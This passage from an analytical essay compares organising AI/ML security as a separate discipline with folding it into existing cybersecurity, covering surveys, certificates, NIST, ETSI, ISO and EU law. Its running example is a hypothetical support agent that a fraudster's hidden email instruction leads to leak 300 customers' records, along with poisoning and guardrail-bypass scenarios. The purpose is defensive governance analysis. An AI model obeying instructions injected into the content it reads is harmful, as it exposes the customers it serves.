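Recent surveys are much larger but less precise. ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security staff, surveyed 16,029 cybersecurity professionals for its 2025 workforce study. Artificial intelligence was the most common skills need, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36%, according to charts in NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). In June 2026 ISC2 reported that 47% of security leaders considered AI the most pressing training need. ISC2 ran these surveys and sells certificates and courses. "AI" in the surveys can also mean using AI for security work, so the figures overstate the demand for people who can protect a model.

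The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) covers new jobs more directly. SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, surveyed 947 people, mostly security leaders. Among organisations that were adding roles, 34% had filled posts for AI or ML security specialists and 32% had added AI security engineers. Rob T. Lee found more than 2,500 advertisements for AI or ML security engineers in March, and said the category barely existed three years earlier.

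This is some evidence for the separate-discipline view, since employers are paying for specialists. But the percentages leave out organisations that added no roles, and a job title doesn't show what the person does. A company could give the title "AI security engineer" to someone who mostly manages accounts and permissions for AI agents.

The same survey suggests that retraining is still patchy. Only 38% of organisations gave staff comprehensive AI security training, although 54% had AI governance policies. Lack of time was the greatest barrier to training in general for 60% of respondents. SANS sells training, so it benefits from the conclusion that skills are a bigger problem than headcount. The answers may still be accurate, but an independent survey that asked who tests and defends deployed models would be more useful.

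### How professional bodies classify the work

The US government's Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework) is a catalogue of security jobs and the knowledge they require. In the SANS survey, 56% of organisations used it or its European counterpart to define roles. The framework treats AI security as a "competency area", a body of knowledge and skills that people in many jobs might need, rather than a "work role" with its own list of tasks. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) gave the area 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

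That release also changed what the area covers. The earlier description, which CISA reproduces, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and countering malicious uses. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, while maximising their benefits and limiting their risks. This is closer to general literacy for security staff than to the job of testing models.

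NIST's *Change Logs*, updated in May 2026, list one later version, 2.2.0, which added a work role for managing supply-chain risk but none for AI. So far, NIST has added AI only as a topic. In March 2025, it gave security engineers for industrial control systems, the closest earlier parallel to ML security, their own work role. It may do the same for AI, since Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, writes in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that roles may need to be updated or created.

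The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British guide to the field, keeps AI security outside its core. Rashid (2024), in *Foundations and Resources for the Community*, explained that the core covers established foundations and leaves out "still-emerging, nascent, topics". CyBOK typically covers newer areas in supplementary guides, including Cavallaro and De Cristofaro's 2023 guide to attacks on models and defences against them, which was written before agents were common. This classification doesn't settle whether machine-learning security is a new discipline, because editors might leave out either an immature part of security or the beginning of a separate field.

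The US National Security Agency comes closest to recognising machine-learning security as a field. In 2025 it launched two programmes of study for colleges, "SecureAI" on protecting AI systems and "AICyber" on using AI in security work, according to NIST's webinar. Both begin with seven units, three on cybersecurity and computing and four on AI. SecureAI then requires six more, including advanced mathematics, deep learning, attacks on learning systems, and security throughout an AI system's life. Network defence is a core unit only in AICyber.

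A SecureAI graduate may therefore resemble a data scientist with security training more than a security engineer with some AI training. The programme's designers evidently thought a short addition to an ordinary security course would not be enough. By July 2026, when both programmes were still new, ten institutions had validated AICyber programmes and only three had validated SecureAI ones.

Certificates mostly take the opposite approach, adding AI to an existing security career. In 2023 Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate covering attacks on machine learning, but several organisations now offer one on AI security:

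- ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, offers a credential in AI security management. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* offers it to people who already hold one of two established security certificates. ISACA devotes 31% of the exam to governance and programme management.
- CompTIA launched SecAI+ in February 2026. It covers both securing AI and using it in security work, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (2026). ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+* says that CompTIA designed it to sit on top of its general security certificates and recommends about two years of security experience.

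ISC2 covers AI in its existing security certifications and is also developing a separate one. In April 2026 it published a guide showing where AI appears in more than 50 subject areas across its existing exams, and from September its entry-level certificate included AI concepts in all five areas. ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) announced a separate AI security certificate, with a pilot exam expected by the end of the year. Its developers plan to study how practitioners apply "established security principles" to AI. ISC2 could sell this certificate whether or not AI security is a new discipline, but even here its work starts from the view that AI security extends classical security.

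### How each arrangement can fail

A separate team may have no power to change the systems it studies. Suppose the appliance company's specialists show that a rewritten email gets past the guardrail. The best repair is the $100 limit in the payment service, but another team owns that service and may have other priorities. The specialists might then keep improving the guardrail because it is the part they control. Specialists are also expensive. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, a defence contractor, guessed that a company would need three or four, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. The appliance company could hardly afford a fraction of that.

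After years of preventing SQL injection, retrained security engineers may mistake prompt injection for an input-filtering problem and consider it solved once a filter for the email passes a fixed test. But they also know least privilege, which is the better defence here. A short course could explain why filtering fails and least privilege still works. Least privilege does little to protect the damage classifier, though, and learning to attack that classifier properly takes practice.

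In a mixed team, everyone may assume that somebody else is responsible for security. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," one data scientist told Mink and colleagues. Another participant said security was the security programmer's job. A third said the bank cared about accuracy, so the security staff, not the model builders, would have to adapt. Putting these people in one team doesn't settle who decides whether to use a safer classifier that would reject more honest customers.

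Poisoning makes the problem worse because it involves several jobs. A fraudster's tickets arrive through the customer-service system, a data scientist uses them for retraining, and the false refunds appear months later in the payment records. Mink and colleagues found that people at different stages often didn't know what the others had checked, and some assumed data was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

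Appointing a security expert helps only partly. Mink and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which developers came to rely on the designated expert and stopped treating security as their own concern. They recommend assigning specific tasks to specific people, along with "champions", enthusiastic members of the ML team who promote security among their colleagues. They also suggest a dedicated ML security role if the company can afford one, or otherwise someone on the security team who understands machine learning reasonably well. Zeltser, writing for the SANS Institute, likewise suggests using the AI Defense Matrix to decide who owns each control, starting with ownership and policy.

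For the appliance company, a small mixed team with named owners seems best. A security engineer would own the agent's permissions and logs, and a data scientist would own the training tickets and the classifier's accuracy. One manager would settle conflicts between security and accuracy and have the authority to switch the agent off. The company could hire outside specialists to attack the classifier before launch and after each major retraining. A firm that trains LLMs for thousands of customers has a much stronger case for a permanent specialist team, because its customers cannot repair the model themselves and the team's cost is small compared with the number of systems it protects.

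## Governance: adding AI to existing security rules or writing separate ones

Whoever secures the support agent will eventually have to show an auditor, a regulator or a large customer that the work is adequate, and will need written rules to measure it against. NIST is adding AI to security frameworks that many organisations already use, while the UK government and ETSI, a European standards body, have written separate documents for AI. NIST's approach fits the extension view. Separate documents seem to fit the separate-discipline view, but the documents' titles are a poor guide to what they tell companies to do.

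### NIST's additions to its own frameworks

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary and lists the results a company should achieve under each of six functions. A "profile" of the framework sets priorities for one setting. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) set out a preliminary draft profile for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They write that it is "not meant to replace existing frameworks". It puts advice about AI under the framework's existing headings, so a company could add the advice to its current security plan.

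The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns ML security. Its examples include AI in customer service, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, so the support agent is within its scope.

The profile is still unfinished. Public comments closed in January 2026 and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but the project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulties raised at a January workshop included governance, inconsistent terms and how to keep the profile stable over time.

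NIST's second project starts from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards such as access limits and logging. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and companies may. An overlay adapts it to one kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five uses: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The support agent would come under single agents and the damage classifier under predictive AI.

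So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an outline of the predictive overlay, in January 2026. (The odd name dates from October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST has also kept its taxonomy of attacks up to date, and in November it released a draft that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). But a taxonomy describes attacks and countermeasures without setting out which ones a company must deal with. A company launching a support agent today therefore can't get a finished set of controls for agents from NIST's overlays.

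### Why the UK wrote a separate code

The UK government moved faster with a separate document, proposing a voluntary code of practice in May 2024 that would later become the basis of a global standard. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* limited the proposal to security risks to AI, leaving out wider safety questions and attacks that use AI. This scope is close to the definition of ML security used here.

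The UK government published its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide* (2025), the government argued that AI needed its own code because of its "distinct differences" from software. It listed these differences as data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" and the way organisations manage data. It also said that companies in the AI supply chain needed to know what baseline security to provide.

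The differences are a good reason to update a company's list of threats, but they don't show that existing frameworks can't cover them. The need for a clear baseline is probably a better argument for separate rules. A developer who has never read a security standard may find one short document about AI more useful than a catalogue of general controls, even if most of the advice is old.

The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that, of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the proposal, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Opponents who gave reasons often said either that a new standard was unnecessary or that the government should make the requirements compulsory at once. These objections are nearly opposite, so the 11% does not measure support for the extension view.

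Other respondents were confused by the number of government security codes. The government was also preparing codes for software vendors and for company boards, and expected organisations to combine whichever ones applied to them. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects, though very few gave figures. Some doubted they could find people with the right skills.

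techUK, a trade association, objected that a code of practice should contain principles, not prescriptive requirements. It also pointed out that an earlier voluntary code had turned into legislation because too few companies followed it, and asked the government to explain how it would decide whether to regulate.

The government kept the code voluntary but changed many of its details, and two of the changes are relevant to the dispute over disciplines. It placed AI training inside a company's wider security training, to make clear that it wasn't proposing "an entirely separate regime". It also cut back the requirements on attack testing, partly because respondents found them too detailed and partly because no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. The second reason reflects the same unsettled standards of evidence that make guardrails hard to assess.

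### From a British code to a European standard

The government took the code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) issued it that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A full European standard, EN 304 223, replaced the specification in December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the new version and withdraw any conflicting standards.

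That deadline applies to the standards bodies, not to companies. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. A company follows it by choice or because a customer contract requires it. The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment, but not those that academics build purely for research.

According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard treats AI as "a distinct category of technology". Yet ETSI defines AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity", which is the extension view. Similarly, a UK agency signed the Five Eyes guidance against treating AI security as a standalone discipline, even though the government had already published a separate code. A separate document is consistent with the extension view, because it can cover one part of a larger field.

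### What the 72 provisions ask for

ETSI's standard has 72 provisions under 13 principles. We can tell how many depend on machine learning by replacing "AI system" or "model" with "program" in each provision and checking whether it loses anything. This test sorts the provisions into three groups.

| Group | Provisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | 44 | Grant the system only the permissions it needs |
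| A familiar practice adapted to a machine-learning asset or attack | 21 | Keep a log of changes to system prompts |
| Work that makes little sense without a trained model | 7 | Test whether outputs reveal the training data |

The seven are to:

- design the system to withstand adversarial attacks
- make its outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable
- check and clean the data used to build the model, and repeat this when user feedback changes the model
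- test whether outputs let someone reverse-engineer the model or its training data
- test whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system
- monitor the system's internal states where that would help security
- watch for changes in the model's behaviour over time

Some of these classifications are debatable. Cleaning data could count as ordinary input validation, and a requirement to document where public training data came from could move into the smallest group. But someone would have to reclassify dozens of provisions before most of the standard was specific to machine learning.

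The newer provisions also have weaker wording. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of all 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement, but only two of the seven newer ones do, those on withstanding attacks and on cleaning data. An auditor can easily check that a company has an incident plan, but judging whether it has tested a model's outputs enough is much harder.

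The standard sets no threshold even for the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. If that requirement is taken literally, the damage classifier would fail it, since nobody knows how to make such a classifier resist every altered photograph. ETSI seems to accept this, because it warns in another provision that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, but an assessor will still need to judge how much resistance is enough.

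ETSI's introduction lists prompt injection among the reasons for a separate standard, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The provision on permissions would help most against it, and that provision is ordinary least privilege.

NIST's profile has no new requirements to count, because it uses the general framework's headings throughout. Anything specific to machine learning has to appear in the advice under those headings. The two designs therefore differ less in practice than they appear to. ETSI adds a few new requirements to many existing ones, while NIST keeps the existing requirements and adds its new advice under them.

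### The two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission separate AI from security in a different way. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how it manages AI. Both standards are voluntary, and independent auditors can certify a company against either.

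An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 security controls. A similar annex to ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine headings, such as assessing an AI system's impact on people, managing its data and informing those it affects. None of the headings is security. A company that holds only the AI certificate has therefore shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but not that a stranger's email can't make its agent leak customer records. Neither standard requires a company to manage AI and security separately, and because the two share a structure, one team can run both with a single set of policies, internal audits and management reviews.

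### How EU law divides the work

These documents are voluntary, but European Union law uses both approaches and can impose fines. The AI Act is the separate law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attacks such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning, according to a guide from the compliance site Standard Intelligence.

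The general instrument is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. It sets security requirements for the product and for how its manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. A high-risk AI system can fall under both laws, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act says how compliance with that law counts towards the other. The European Union treats the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

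1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet its requirements too.
3. The manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

Under the last condition, a manufacturer cannot pass with good patching and strong passwords alone. It must also address attacks on the model, even though it documents this work under a general security law. The manufacturer generally goes through one assessment, under the AI Act's procedure, to avoid duplicate checks.

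The credit covers only cybersecurity. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that accuracy and robustness remain under Article 15. This division is harder to apply to a trained model than to ordinary software. It is a security failure if a fraudster alters a photograph to fool the damage classifier, but a robustness failure if poor lighting causes the same error. The same weights may cause both failures, and an engineer who retrains the model to fix one will probably affect the other.

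The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept this arrangement but delayed the main duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also copied the rule on credit into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, six days before those duties would have begun.

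| Law | Duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main security duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A manufacturer whose product falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI-specific law may have to meet the general security rules almost eight months before the AI-specific ones. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

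The amended AI Act also encourages companies to combine this work with their existing processes. The European Union says that the Act covers risks specific to AI, including unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders, but that companies may assess these within their existing risk and quality management systems. It promises guidance on this by August 2027. EU law therefore sets separate requirements for AI but lets companies meet them through existing processes, which seems sensible.

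The appliance company's support agent probably falls outside both sets of duties. Answering customer email and paying small refunds aren't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the company runs the agent itself instead of selling it. If the company sold a connected kettle with a built-in assistant, the Cyber Resilience Act would apply.

### One leak in two companies

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an email, and an AI support agent replies with the names, addresses and order histories of 300 other customers, some of whom live in the EU. The agent can do this because its account can read every order.

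The most urgent legal duty has nothing to do with AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives the company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the company must tell them as well. The notice has to describe the kind of data, roughly how many people it concerns, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. All of this would be the same if the fraudster had used a stolen password. (A separate bill to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).)

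Two hypothetical versions of the company govern AI security differently. The first has added AI to its security programme, which follows NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 27001. The second has an AI governance team that follows ETSI's standard and ISO/IEC 42001, alongside an ordinary security team. Real companies will vary, but these two might respond as follows.

| Step | AI inside the security programme | Separate AI governance |
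|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An alert about outgoing data reaches the security engineer on call | A complaint about a strange reply reaches the AI team |
| Stopping the leak | The engineer revokes the agent's credentials | The AI team pauses the agent, then asks security to cut its access to orders |
| Telling the regulator | The privacy officer, as in any breach | The privacy officer, once the AI team recognises the reply as a breach |
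| Evidence to hand | Access logs, outgoing email, account permissions | The full text the LLM received, prompt and model versions, earlier attack tests |
| First repair | Limit the agent to the sender's own orders | Rewrite the system prompt and retrain the guardrail |

The first company does better in the first few hours. Its staff have handled leaks before, they control the agent's account, and their logs show whose records were leaked. But they may have more trouble explaining what happened. If the logging plan covers database queries but not the text sent to the LLM, nobody can prove that the email caused the leak or find other customers who received similar replies. The staff might correctly record the cause as "excessive permissions" and close the case, but the agent would still follow the next injected instruction that its remaining permissions allow.

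The second company can probably reproduce the attack within an hour, because it has kept the prompt and knows which model version was running. Its weak point is the handoff between the teams. If the AI team receives the complaint on Monday and treats it as a quality problem until Wednesday, the regulator may well decide that the 72 hours began on Monday.

ETSI's standard would not lead the second company to make that mistake. It requires an incident plan, a recovery plan, logging and minimal permissions, and recommends helping affected users contain the damage, all of which are ordinary security practices. Its useful additions are an audit log for prompts and a rule that a developer that can't fix a threat must tell the organisations running its system, which must then tell their users. Under ETSI's definitions, the LLM's supplier is a developer. The appliance company is an operator, and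 also a developer if it has trained the LLM further on its own tickets, so it might have to give warnings as well as receive them.

Neither company has complete official guidance on handling such an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a meeting of more than 400 people about this subject. The remaining work includes updating NIST's general incident-response guidelines, collecting better evidence, and clarifying how responsibility is divided among model developers, companies that deploy models, and users. NIST plans to extend the general guidelines and is also exploring new resources for model developers, so even the body most committed to adding AI to existing rules expects to need some separate material.

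### The cost of each design

Separate governance for AI tends to duplicate work. ETSI's standard includes provisions for an asset inventory, supplier checks, staff training, an incident plan and a vulnerability disclosure policy. A company with a decent security programme already has all of these. If the AI team builds its own versions, two sets of auditors will ask similar questions about the same agent, and the two inventories will gradually become inconsistent. The extra work is hardest on small companies, some of which may decide to skip the AI version.

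Adding AI to existing security rules can hide failures that a general control wasn't written to catch. For example, SP 800-53 includes a control on validating input. An auditor may see that the support agent has a guardrail and record the control as met. The audit report then treats a guardrail with a measured detection rate the same as an enforced limit. NIST could prevent this by defining in its overlays what the control means for an agent, but the overlay for agents doesn't exist yet.

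For the appliance company, hidden failures are easier to fix than duplicated governance. It could keep one inventory, one incident plan and one person in charge, and take from ETSI's standard only the 28 provisions that add something about machine learning, which would fit on two or three pages. The most valuable are probably those that require a log of prompts, records of where training tickets came from, and monitoring for changes in the classifier's behaviour. Wherever the company relies on a measured success rate, it should record the rate and who tested it in its audit report, instead of a pass.

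A firm that trains LLMs for thousands of customers has more reason to want a separate standard, because the seven provisions that concern trained models cover much of its security work. Five of the seven are recommendations, and the standard sets no pass mark for any of them. Agreement on how hard testers must try to break a model, and on what results are good enough to release it, would help such a firm more than a longer list of AI-specific rules.
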